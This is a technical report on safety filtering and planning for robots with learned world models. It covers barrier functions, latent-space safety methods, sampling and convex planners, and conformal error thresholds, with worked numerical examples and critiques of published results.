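This filter does nothing until V falls to a threshold, then takes over completely. A barrier function leads to earlier and gentler corrections because it limits how much of the safety margin the robot may use up in one step. It is a function h of the state, and the robot may take only actions for which

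h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now),

with α between 0 and 1. If h is zero or positive now, it will still be so after the step, and the same holds for every later step. The robot therefore stays in the set where h ≥ 0, which must not contain any violations.

Younger uses α = 0.05, so the robot has to keep at least 95% of h at each step. From h = 1 m, it may come up to 5 cm closer in the first step, and it needs at least 14 steps to halve its margin. With α = 0 it could never come closer, and with α = 1 it could use up the whole margin in one step. The effect of α also depends on the length of a step. Over one second, α = 0.05 preserves at least 60% of the margin at ten steps a second, but only 0.6% at a hundred.

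All this assumes that some available action meets the condition. Suppose h is the distance to the wall, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the cart is again 1 m away at 3 m/s. With α = 0.05, the cart must be at least 0.95 m away after the step, but full braking leaves it only 0.72 m away. A larger α only delays the problem. Even with α = 1, the cart reaches the wall after five steps at a speed of 1 m/s, and no action can satisfy the condition in the sixth.

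A function is therefore a barrier function only if every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action that satisfies the condition. Younger's h is a learned distance to the nearest hazard, minus a buffer. A low prediction error shows that the network estimates distance well, but even a perfectly measured distance would not show that the robot can always brake or turn in time.

For the cart, h = d − v²/8 is a valid choice, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. But a small α forces the cart to brake early. At 3 m/s, coasting for a tenth of a second reduces h by 0.3 m. With α = 0.05, the cart may do this only if h is at least 6 m, which means it is at least 7.1 m from the wall. With α = 0.5, it may do so at distances down to 1.7 m.

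The exact reachability value V is also a barrier function wherever it is zero or positive, because the Bellman equation implies that the best action never lowers V. An engineer can therefore use a learned V as the barrier function h, provided it is accurate enough.

### Barriers in latent space

V needs more than the correct sign for this purpose. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a failure classifier gives nearly all safe states a similar score, which drops steeply at the boundary. The resulting V is flat over most of the safe set, so a careful pull and a rough one score almost the same until the robot is close to the boundary.

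They prove a limit on how steep V can be. If ℓ has the Lipschitz constant L_ℓ and the dynamics have the constant L, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) },

provided that γL is below 1. A smooth margin function therefore gives a smooth V. The formula doesn't prove the reverse, that a steep margin function must give a steep V, though the paper draws this conclusion too. It also rarely applies to difficult motions. With γ = 0.9999, it excludes any system that magnifies small differences by more than about 0.01% per step, such as a bag about to tip.

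LatentCBF trains the margin function ℓ on the same yes-or-no labels but adds a gradient penalty. It picks points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest step-to-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy.

As a second change, LatentCBF takes half of the imagined runs used to train V from the task policy. The recovery policy avoids risky actions, so a network trained only on that policy's imagined runs has little data for evaluating how a task policy grasps and drags the bag. In a test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version without this mixture moved the arm erratically and spilled in 20% of the trials.

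While the robot runs, the filter samples thousands of candidate actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition, and executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If none qualifies, the recovery policy takes over. Scoring 7,600 candidates took about 10 milliseconds, because the network estimates the value of an action directly. When the filter instead ran each candidate through the world model, 50 candidates exceeded the graphics card's memory.

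In the driving task, the average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter that used the same V. Part of this difference arose because the gradient penalty had made the switching filter's corrections larger. The average correction was 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the switching filter without the penalty, a reduction of about 27%.

The results with the real bag are clearer. The robot made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions.

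| | Spilled | Safe, but never lifted the bag | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Both filters prevented every spill, but the switching filter mostly did so by holding the bag down, while LatentCBF guided the arm to a better grasp. LatentCBF's average success rate of 80% depends on the chosen starting positions. It succeeded every time from two of them but in only 40% of attempts from the third, where its corrections sometimes took the task policy into unfamiliar situations. With no spills in 60 attempts, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

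*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) uses a barrier function, h, to plan arm movements around an obstacle. A VAE compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, and the planner moves through this latent space towards the goal. If a step would lower h too much, the planner corrects it in the direction in which h rises fastest. Suppose h must be at least 0.8, the proposed step gives 0.5, and h rises by 2 per unit of distance in that direction. The shortfall of 0.3 divided by 2 gives a correction of 0.15. This brings h to exactly 0.8 only if h changes linearly between the proposed and corrected points.

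They tested 21 values of α in 500 simulated scenarios each. The table shows four of them for a fixed obstacle.

| α | Paths without a collision | Goal reached without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 87.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.20 | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| 1.00 | 58.4% | 58.0% |

Ravula and Ramesh choose 0.20 because it has the highest success rate. Its lead over 0.05 is small enough to be chance, and 18% of its paths collide, compared with 13% for 0.05, so 0.05 looks like the safer choice. Both settings did better than the best of 35 versions of the planner with an ordinary collision classifier, which succeeded in 63.6% of scenarios. With four possible obstacle positions, the barrier planner's success rate rose to 83.8%.

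With random obstacles, the success rate fell to 33.0%. The barrier did worse than the classifier-based planner it was meant to replace, which had succeeded in 70.5% of random scenarios in Ravula and Ramesh's own reproduction. They attribute the result to having too little data for the more varied task and to training on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles. Before correction, the average value of h during planning was about −0.28. At that value, the condition with α = 0.05 requires h to rise only to −0.266 at the next step. A barrier condition therefore brings a robot back to the safe set very slowly, though it is good at keeping one there.

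Some planners generate a whole path from a single latent vector, so one correction has to make every point of the path safe. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) combines the barrier values h₀, …, h_H along the path into a smooth minimum,

m = −(1/β) log Σₖ exp(−β hₖ).

With β = 10 and values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, m is 0.18, below the true minimum of 0.2, so the approximation is conservative. The analysis assumes that the slope of m is never zero where the path is unsafe. A classifier that gives all violations the same score would violate this assumption.

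### Scoring only recorded actions

The maximum in the Bellman equation covers all actions, including those missing from the data. If the world model wrongly predicts a good result for one of these missing actions, the maximum selects it, and later backups also raise the values of earlier states.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) counter this by giving unfamiliar states low barrier values. They train the barrier to be positive on recorded safe states and negative on recorded violations, and to satisfy the barrier condition on safe recorded steps. They also sample random actions, predict the resulting states, and add a loss term that lowers the barrier's value at those states. They report that this improved safety in four simulated tasks with little effect on performance.

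But their labels mark only whether a state is itself a violation. If a log contained the cart at 1 m and 3 m/s, training would raise the barrier's value there, even though a crash is certain. Their basic navigation task hardly tests this, because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop at once.

The approach of Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, calculates backwards from failure but uses only recorded steps. For a recorded state x and the next recorded state x′, the barrier B learns the target

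(1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), B(x′) }.

Without the maximum over actions, fitting B with an ordinary squared error would make it describe the average behaviour in the log. Suppose three runs pass through nearly the same state with the bag. The robot jerks the bag upwards in the first, keeps lifting in the second and holds still in the third, which gives targets of −2, −1 and 1.5. Their average is −0.5, so the state would count as unsafe, although holding still saves the sweets.

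Expectile regression weights the squared error by τ when the target is above the current estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, the result is the ordinary average. In the example, the estimate rises to 0.95 with τ = 0.9 and to 1.44 with τ = 0.99. The estimate can approach the best recorded outcome but can't exceed it. Because each target uses the learned value of the next state, the method can also combine the beginning of one run with the recovery from another.

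Expectile regression treats a good outcome the same way whether it came from the action or from luck. If all three runs had used the same action and only one had ended well by chance, a value of 1.44 would be far too high. Tayal and colleagues prefer an expectile to a strict maximum partly because rare lucky outcomes distort it less, but setting τ = 0.99 removes most of that protection.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to drive around a round obstacle. The log had 1,500 runs with random steering, and an imitation policy proposed the commands. Each result is an average over five training runs with 500 test episodes.

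| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 48.9% |
| With Tabbara and Sibai's barrier | 93.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| With V-OCBF, τ = 0.5 | 96.5% |
| With V-OCBF, τ = 0.99 | 98.3% |
| With a barrier trained through a learned model | 94.6% |

In the last row, training the barrier through a learned model more than tripled the collision rate, which supports the decision to avoid unrecorded actions. Most of the improvement over Tabbara and Sibai's barrier is already present at τ = 0.5, so it comes largely from calculating backwards and less from the expectile. Raising τ enlarged the region classified as safe, yet collisions became rarer. Tayal and colleagues describe the barrier as more conservative near danger at high τ, which is hard to reconcile with their own plots, where the unsafe region shrinks.

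V-OCBF still needs a learned model while the car is driving, to predict how a command will change B. The state's rate of change is assumed to be f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. This makes the barrier condition linear in u, so a standard solver can quickly find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Replacing the learned model with the true equations of motion raised the share of episodes without a collision from 98.3% to 99.5%.

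On five simulated walking and swimming robots with speed limits, V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates of the methods compared. In all these tests, the barrier received the robot's state directly and an exact formula for the margin. For the bag, only images and a failure classifier are available, and V-OCBF has not been tried under those conditions. Tayal and colleagues state that even for the car, the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

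## Planning under the learned constraint

An engineer can use the networks trained so far to check any given plan, but still needs a way to find plans worth checking. A ten-step plan for an arm with seven joints consists of 70 numbers. Even if each number could take only three values, there would be more than 10³³ plans, too many to check one by one.

### Planning by sampling

Most planners for learned world models draw plans at random and improve them over a few rounds. The cross-entropy method (CEM) works like this:

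1. Draw several hundred action sequences from a normal distribution that has its own mean and spread for each action at each step.
2. Run every sequence through the world model and score it, usually by the predicted reward plus an estimate of the reward after the horizon.
3. Keep the best tenth or so, known as the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites, and start again.

After a few rounds the distribution is narrow, and the robot executes the first action of its mean. At the next time step, the planner usually starts from the old mean shifted by one step.

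Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) differs from CEM in the last step. CEM weights all elites equally, while MPPI weights a plan with score s in proportion to exp(s/T), so a small T concentrates the weight on the best plans. Suppose three elites for the toy bag begin with lifts of 4, 2 and 0 cm and score 3, 2.5 and 1. CEM's new mean for the first lift is 2 cm. With T = 0.5, MPPI gives the three plans weights of 72%, 27% and 1%, so its mean is 3.4 cm.

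The mean of several good plans can be a bad plan. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight into it. Younger's versions of CEM and MPPI therefore run the mean through the world model too. If the mean fails the safety check, the robot follows the best single sequence instead.

### Penalty, rejection or ranking

The simplest way to include the constraint is to subtract a penalty from the score. In the toy example, lifting the bag by 4, 4 and 4 cm gains 12 cm but raises the stir to 7, one unit over the limit. Lifting it by 4, 4 and 2 cm gains 10 cm and stays within the limit. If each centimetre is worth one point and each unit of excess loses one point, the plan that spills scores 11 and the other scores 10. A penalty of 3 points per unit makes the second plan score higher, but a task where exceeding the limit gains more reward would need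 a larger penalty, so no single penalty is right for every task.

Rejection avoids this choice by discarding every plan with a predicted violation. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) describe constrained CEM as allowing only plans whose predicted cost is below a threshold to become elites.

Rejection becomes less effective as the horizon gets longer. Suppose each step of a random plan is acceptable with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other steps. About 11% of 10-step plans then survive (0.8¹⁰), but only 0.12% of 30-step plans. Out of 512 plans, about 55 survive at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 30, fewer than one survives on average, and about half of all attempts produce no acceptable plan. About 81 would survive at that horizon if 65,536 plans were sampled. The decline is less steep in practice because real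 steps aren't independent, since a robot that has driven into a hazard is usually still in it at the next step. The decline is worst where safe routes are narrow.

Ranking plans helps when none of them meets the barrier condition. Younger's samplers rank every plan that meets the condition above every plan that doesn't, and sort the failing plans by their total violation. If every plan in the first round fails, the elites are the plans with the smallest total violation, and the next round starts closer to the permitted region. Plain rejection would produce no elites in this case, so the planner couldn't use the first round to improve the next.

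### Plans that have to end near a past success

The image-based pipeline in this report is largely based on *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). *LS3* trains a VAE that compresses 64-by-64-pixel images into 32 numbers. It then uses these latent states to train an ensemble of transition models, a classifier for violations, a classifier for the goal, and a value function that estimates how long the robot still needs to reach the goal.

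They also trained a classifier for the safe set, which they define as the states from which the robot has completed the task before. The robot can presumably do so again from those states, and completing the task avoids a violation. The planner can therefore account for danger beyond its horizon without calculating backwards from failure. If every plan for the bag must end in a state from which an earlier lift succeeded, the planner rejects any plan that leads to a spill just after its last step, provided that the classifier is right.

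The obvious labels would be 1 for states from successful runs and 0 for all others. But a failed run often begins well. If a robot pushes two blocks correctly and knocks the third off the table, the states before the mistake were fine. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier S on the target

max{ 1 if the state belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ S(next state) }.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state in a failed run resembles the successful runs so closely that its S value is 0.95. The target for the state before it is then about 0.86, and the target for the one before that is about 0.77. In the pushing task, a classifier trained on the plain labels led to significantly worse results.

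At each time step, the planner looks for the action sequence that solves

maximise E[ g(z₁) + … + g(z_{H−1}) + V(z_H) ]

subject to P( z_H is in the safe set ) ≥ p and P( zᵢ is a violation ) ≤ δ for i = 0, …, H − 1.

Here z₀ is the encoded current image, g is the goal classifier and V is the value function. The expected value and the probabilities come from the learned transition models. CEM solves the problem approximately, giving a large negative reward to plans that break either constraint. For the pushing task, it drew 1,000 sequences in each of five rounds and simulated each sequence 20 times, for a total of 100,000 simulations per action.

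Both constraints are looser than they look. Wilcox and colleagues set δ to 0.2 in all their experiments, and the limit applies to each predicted state separately. If each of the four future states it covers in a five-step plan had an independent 20% chance of a violation, the plan would have a 59% chance of at least one. The safe-set constraint can also be relaxed. A state normally counts as safe if S is at least 0.8, but if CEM finds no plan that ends in such a state, the program multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and tries again.

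The log for the pushing task had 500 successful demonstrations and 300 runs with random movements or violations. The two easier tasks were steering a point around an obstacle and reaching past a forbidden zone with a two-joint arm. Each had 50 demonstrations and 50 runs with violations, and the arm task also had 100 short random runs. LS3 then kept learning online. In simulation, it retrained the networks on the new data after every ten runs, so each new success could enlarge the safe set.

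The table gives the share of these online runs that finished the task, followed by the share with a violation. SACfD imitates the demonstrations and then learns by trial and error. One version adds a learned recovery policy. AWAC learns from the whole log and then continues learning online.

| Method | Navigation | Reaching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 98.8% / 0.5% | 87.0% / 10.2% | 64.8% / 10.7% |
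| LS3 without the safe set | 81.8% / 1.9% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% |
| SACfD | 0% / 0.6% | 50.2% / 14.6% | 42.5% / 3.3% |
| SACfD with recovery policy | 0% / 0.1% | 47.3% / 14.2% | 46.6% / 5.4% |
| AWAC | 31.2% / 10.4% | 25.5% / 39.8% | 0.6% / 13.8% |

LS3 had the highest completion rate on all three tasks. The safe set more than halved violations in the reaching task. In the pushing task, it nearly doubled the completion rate but hardly changed violations.

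In that task, LS3 pushed blocks off the table two to three times as often as the two versions of SACfD. Wilcox and colleagues explain that SACfD finished less often and so spent less time near the edge. That can only be part of the reason, because LS3 also had more violations per finished run. It had one for every 6 finished runs, compared with one for every 13 for SACfD and one for every 9 for SACfD with a recovery policy.

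The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. The robot held one end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. Wilcox and colleagues recorded 420 demonstrations, which kept well clear of the obstacle, and 150 partly random runs. LS3 soon found faster routes than the demonstrations. Neither version of SACfD learned the task, and both had more violations than LS3. The results are averaged over only three training runs, and all the methods received images in which the cable was already separated from the background.

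In a purely offline project, the safe set could not grow. The planner could still improve on the demonstrations, but it would always have to stay within H steps of states there is reason to trust.

### Correcting one plan instead of drawing thousands

Younger's planner uses the constraint to calculate how the plan should change, whereas a sampler uses it to sort plans it has already drawn. The planner does this with successive convex programming (SCP), which replaces a difficult problem with a series of easy ones.

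The earlier cart, with brakes of 4 m/s², needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, so its highest safe speed 2 m from the wall is 4 m/s. If the current plan is to drive at 3 m/s, a planner that maximises speed under the constraint replaces the curve v²/8 with its tangent at 3 m/s, which gives a limit of 4.17 m/s. The true stopping distance at that speed is 2.17 m, so the cart would hit the wall. But a new tangent at 4.17 m/s gives a limit of 4.003 m/s, and the next one gives 4 m/s almost exactly.

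Younger does the same with the whole plan. Leaving out a tiny charge for large motor commands, the problem is to

maximise Σₖ γᵏ r(zₖ, uₖ) + γᴺ V(z_N), with k running from 0 to N − 1,

subject to zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, uₖ) and h(zₖ₊₁) ≥ 0.95 h(zₖ) at every step.

The second condition is the barrier condition, where h is the learned distance to the nearest hazard minus a safety margin. In each iteration, the program replaces all the networks with their linear approximations at the current plan. This gives a quadratic program, which a standard solver handles reliably.

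A tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve, so the program adds a penalty for moving away from the current plan. It then evaluates the new plan with the actual networks. If the improvement is at least a quarter of what the tangents predicted, the new plan replaces the current one. Otherwise the program doubles the penalty and tries again, up to 40 iterations in all. Slack variables allow a plan to violate the barrier condition, with a large penalty for doing so, because otherwise the solver would return nothing when no permitted plan exists.

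The tangents are useful only if the networks do not bend too sharply. Younger limits the Lipschitz constant of each network, uses a smooth activation function, and proves a bound on the error. For a three-layer network with a Lipschitz limit of 1.5, the bound is 0.005 after a move of length 0.01, but 0.52 after a move of length 0.1. Real errors should be much smaller, since the worst case requires many nearly tied values inside the network. The limit helped in practice, as the program ran out of iterations less often on limited networks in 18 of 20 comparisons.

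SCP only finds the best plan near its starting point. If the starting plan passes a hazard on the wrong side, small corrections won't move it to the other side. Younger therefore runs a small MPPI search first, with six rounds of 512 sequences, and starts SCP from the result unless the previous plan is better.

The main comparison covers 240 episodes per planner on the two navigation tasks. SCP, which plans from a sampled start, had a violation in 21% of episodes. MPPI and CEM each had one in 25%, although they drew 128 times as many sequences, a number chosen so that all three planners took about the same time. The difference is too small to be reliable. The 95% interval for the difference between SCP and MPPI, for instance, runs from 9 percentage points in favour of SCP to 1.5 against it. The difference also depends on the world model, and is practically zero when averaged over the six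 models Younger trained with a horizon of 10. Without the sampled start, SCP had a violation in 58% of episodes.

SCP earned clearly more reward than the large samplers at longer horizons. But at a horizon of 20, MPPI and CEM with only 512 sequences did about as well as SCP, and they are much faster. At a horizon of 10, they take 0.03 seconds per action, less than a tenth of SCP's time. SCP takes 2.2 to 3.6 seconds per action at the longer horizons. This difference in speed is a reason to prefer the small samplers for a moving robot.

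### What a certified plan certifies

Younger calls a plan certified if SCP has stopped making progress and the plan, run through the learned model, meets the barrier condition at every step. Such a plan is approximately a KKT point, so it is permitted in the model and no small change would improve it. A much better plan may exist elsewhere. The certificate doesn't cover what happens after the last step, or whether the model and the learned distance are correct.

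The share of certified plans therefore says little about safety. The table shows results for the smallest and largest margins that Younger tested.

| Task and margin | Plans certified | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 0 m | 97% | 57% |
| Easier task, 0.5 m | 58% | 7% |
| Harder task, 0 m | 81% | 37% |
| Harder task, 0.5 m | 61% | 43% |

On the easier task, planning with no margin produced the most certificates but also the most violations. Without a margin, a plan can pass along the edge of a hazard and still be certified, and an error of a centimetre then causes a violation. A wide margin protects against this but leaves the robot less room. The harder task has so many obstacles that half a metre of clearance was often impossible, and SCP broke the barrier condition on 26% of steps. A margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m worked best there, with violations in 13% of episodes.

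The barrier check is more useful as a warning. With margins of at least 0.1 m, about 1 in 2,500 plans that passed the check were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with about 1 in 30 plans that failed it. Depending on the planner, 93% to 98% of violations came after a failed check. The warnings were equally good for the samplers' plans, so their quality comes from the learned distance and doesn't depend on SCP.

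If SCP converges and the plan still breaks the barrier condition, there is probably no permitted plan nearby, whereas a sampler that finds nothing may have drawn too few plans. Younger's robot doesn't use this information and carries out the flagged plan, because it has no fallback controller. Younger suggests adding one next. The controller would have to tolerate many false alarms, since about 97% of flagged plans led to no violation within ten steps.

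### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 plans that would all take the robot 5 cm into a hazard, and the model's distance predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Each plan has only about a 5% chance of looking safe, but about 48 of them will. The planner will discard the rest, and the robot will carry out one of the 48.

The same happens with rewards. If all plans are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that the effect grows at most in proportion to √(2 log N) for N plans. They also point out that an error shared by all plans doesn't change which one comes first.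 (It can still change whether a plan passes a fixed safety threshold.)

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) states formally that if a planner minimises only a learned cost, nothing keeps its actions or predicted states within the data support. The action sequence with the lowest predicted cost can then lie outside the data, where nobody has checked the model.

Jia and colleagues tested how often this is why a plan fails. Their planners used CEM to reach a goal image, without a safety constraint. For each failed task, they took a solution known to work and scored it with the planner's own model. If the solution scored better than everything CEM had tried, CEM had failed to find it, and a larger search might help. If one of CEM's plans scored at least as well as the known solution, the model's scores were misdirecting the search.

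On Push-T, CEM had missed the solution in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and in 23 of 28 with another. The result was the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. In all 67 failures with the first model and all 85 with the second, CEM had tried a plan that the model rated at least as highly as the solution.

The cost function was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the real outcomes on Metaworld, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one in 94% of random pairs. When they applied it to the predicted outcomes, this fell to 54%, close to chance. A search four times as large found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but it did not reliably change the number of tasks solved. That number went from 45 to 43 with one model and from 27 to 34 with the other.

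Younger's results may show the same effect. At a horizon of 20, CEM earned an average reward of about 2.6 with 512 sequences per round and about 1.4 with 95,040, while MPPI earned 2.1 and 1.7. The differences may be due to chance, since each average comes from only 30 episodes, but the extra computation brought no visible benefit. Because SCP follows the networks' gradients directly, Younger also checked whether it exploits the model more than the sampling planners do. All the planners overestimated the reward, by about 2 points at a horizon of 10, and SCP was no worse than the others.

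### Keeping the planner where the model is accurate

An uncertainty penalty lowers a plan's score where several models disagree, much as in the training of ANYmal's controller. Suppose five models predict that route A passes a hazard at distances of 28 to 32 cm, with an average of 30 cm. For route B they predict 10, 40, 50, 60 and 90 cm, with an average of 50 cm. Route B has the larger average, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves 28 cm for A and 21 cm for B, so the planner chooses A.

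This fails if the models are wrong in the same way. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a simulated driving system whose predictions gradually lost track of obstacles. A probe for obstacles scored 0.85 (0.5 is guessing) on latent states computed from real images, but only 0.71 after 15 predicted steps. Disagreement between the models scored 0.52 as a predictor of obstacles, so the planner's uncertainty term gave no warning.

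Another approach is to restrict plans to the data support. The crudest way is to limit each motor command to the range found in the recordings. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that this removes only some of the plans that exploit a model. This is unsurprising, because a sequence of commands within that range can still take the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover. MOReL, a method described in the survey *World Models* (2026), ends a simulated run as soon as it leaves the data support. LS3's safe set has a similar effect on the last state of a plan, but it is a learned network with its own errors. When Wilcox and colleagues set its threshold too high, the planner steered towards states that the network wrongly rated as very safe.

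The search can also start from recorded runs. Jia and colleagues added pieces of demonstrations that began near the robot's current position and ended near its goal to CEM's initial candidates. On Metaworld, this raised the number of solved tasks from 45 to 88 out of 112 with one model and from 27 to 72 with the other. CEM still minimised the same unreliable cost, but it stayed in a region where a low predicted cost usually meant success.

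On another 168 Metaworld tasks, ignoring the model altogether worked even better. The average of the 30 most similar pieces solved 127 tasks, while CEM with a demonstrated start solved 100 or 102, depending on the model. Most of this lead came from placing the robot's hand correctly at the end. If only the object's position counted, the difference could be due to chance. But averaging failed badly where the path had to be precise. In a task with a wall and a single door, it solved 3 of 64 cases, while CEM with a demonstrated start solved 59. The recorded runs went through the door at different times, so their average went into the wall.

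Latyshev and colleagues object that constrained CEM treats its cost estimates as exact, so they compare each plan with a safe policy that they train alongside the world model. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high as the average predicted for the policy's own actions, and its predicted cost is no higher than the average for those actions. If the model overestimates all costs by the same amount, the result of the comparison doesn't change. The robot executes the planned action only if that action also passes a second check of reward and cost, and otherwise follows the policy. Both checks still use learned estimates, and the whole system learns online.

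An engineer can also train the model on the plans that exploit its errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) finds that intermediate plans during optimisation take the model into states unlike its training data, where its errors build up. The paper proposes repeatedly adding new trajectories to the data and retraining the model. If the new trajectories have to come from the robot, the project is no longer purely offline.

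Errors in the model have less time to grow over a short horizon. In LS3's pushing task, a horizon of 3 worked best. With longer horizons, model errors kept the robot from finishing reliably, and with a horizon of 1 it could hardly improve on what it had already learned. Younger found that longer horizons were safer, since every planner had fewer violations at horizons of 20 and 30 than at 10. The two results are compatible because LS3 has a value function and safe set to account for what happens after the plan ends. Younger's planner has no safe set there, so its horizon must be long enough to include a hazard while the robot can still avoid it. Younger also trained a separate model for each horizon, so some of the improvement may come from the models.

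### Scoring a step that the robot never reaches

Some failures look like model errors but come from the way the planner uses the model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a copy of LeWorldModel on Two-Room that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was best at reaching distant goals, which is evidence against blaming the drop on prediction errors that build up over distance. The paper concludes that the model already contained what was needed to reach these goals and that the planner's objective caused the failures.

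*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Vesessook and Yang, identifies one such fault. A planner often optimises a plan of H steps, carries out only the first K, and then plans again. If it scores only the predicted state after step H, it judges the plan by a step that the robot never reaches before replanning. With H = 10 and K = 2, for example, a plan can waste the first two steps and make up for them in the other eight. The robot carries out the two wasted steps, plans again, and may waste the next two as well.

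Switching to scoring the state after step K fixed the results on Push-T and Two-Room. Summing a cost over all the steps helped substantially on a wider set of tasks. An engineer who had tested only the original version would have wrongly blamed the world model and perhaps collected more data unnecessarily.

Neither change was enough in a version of Two-Room with a distant door, where moving closer to the goal doesn't necessarily bring the robot closer to the door. The best planner that relied on a single latent cost reached the goal in 26.5% of cases. When a planner first chose intermediate points and a separate controller drove to each one, the robot succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7% of cases. Simply retrieving the most similar recorded run also did well.

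Vesessook and Yang studied success, but timing matters just as much for a constraint. A plan that ends safely may violate the constraint on the way, and the first few steps are the only ones the robot is certain to carry out. LS3's safe set applies only to the end of the plan, so LS3 also needs the limit on violations at the earlier steps.

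## When the pipeline guarantees safe behaviour

A plan that avoids failure in the learned model keeps the real robot safe only if six conditions all hold. If any one of them fails, the robot can violate a safety constraint no matter how well the others hold.

The pipeline guarantees safe behaviour only if the learned failure set contains the true one. Suppose the people who labelled the bag recordings marked every spilled sweet but no torn bags. The classifier then gives a torn bag a positive score, and the planner can tear bags if that makes the lift faster. Tests on held-out frames won't reveal the omission, because the same people labelled those frames.

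The observations must contain the information needed to tell whether the robot's behaviour is safe. Camera images alone do not meet this condition for the opaque bottle of rice, because they do not show what is inside.

The bound on the model's error must hold in every state the robot reaches. If every recorded lift was slow, the errors were measured only at low speeds. A planner that chooses a faster lift then relies on a bound that nobody has checked at that speed.

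At every step, the planner must find an acceptable plan or hand over to a safe fallback controller. Younger's robot had no fallback, so it broke this condition whenever it carried out a flagged plan. Holding still is not always a safe fallback, as in the example of the pan of wax on the hotplate.

The pipeline guarantees safe behaviour only if nothing harmful happens between the steps the planner checks. If the planner checks ten positions a second, a cart moving at 3 m/s travels 30 cm between checks. If the cart is 20 cm long, this leaves 10 cm of floor unchecked between consecutive positions, and the planner could miss a narrow post there. A 15 cm margin around every checked position closes this gap, because the cart is never more than 15 cm from a checked position.

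The robot and its surroundings must still behave as they did in the recordings. With brakes of 4 m/s², a cart travelling at 4 m/s can just stop before a wall 2 m away. If wear has reduced the brakes to 3 m/s², the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s, even though the plan was correct when the data was recorded.

### Worst cases, probabilities and the real world

A worst-case guarantee holds for every error up to a stated size. The earlier bound on error growth is an example. It requires a known maximum error, which no finite set of recordings can establish for a neural network that works from camera images.

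A probabilistic guarantee replaces the maximum error with a threshold that the error stays below with a chosen probability. Planners often combine the two kinds of guarantee by making the plan safe against every error below the threshold and using data to show that larger errors are rare.

A guarantee about the model may not hold in the world, and Younger's certificates cover only the model. A bound on the prediction error gets closer to the world, because it limits how far the latent state of the next real image can be from the predicted one. Concluding from that latent state that no sweets have spilled still requires an accurate failure classifier and a sufficient view of the scene.

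### Deriving a threshold from held-out errors

Split conformal prediction computes an error threshold without assuming a shape for the error distribution. The engineer splits the data into training and calibration sets, because a network's errors are usually smaller on its training cases than on new ones. The trained model then makes a prediction for each of the n calibration cases, and the engineer sorts the n errors by size.

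Now a new case arrives. If it is exchangeable with the calibration cases, all orderings of the n + 1 errors are equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is k/(n + 1), or slightly more if there are ties. To keep the probability of a larger error to at most α, the engineer chooses

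k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 2.3 cm, a new error is at most 2.3 cm with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The threshold for the rice bottle follows from the same rule. A new spill falls below the sixth-lowest of 50 predicted probabilities with a probability of 6/51, which is just under the 12% target.

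The rule fails if k comes out larger than n, because there is no such error in the list and the threshold has to be infinite. A finite threshold therefore needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 0.1, nine cases are enough. But a plan has many steps, and the probability that at least one of them exceeds the threshold can be as large as the sum of the separate probabilities. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the errors are independent. If a 10-step plan may fail with a probability of 10%, each step is allowed a 1% probability of failure and needs at least 99 calibration cases. If a 1,000-step plan has the same 10% limit, each step is allowed 0.01% and needs at least 9,999 cases.

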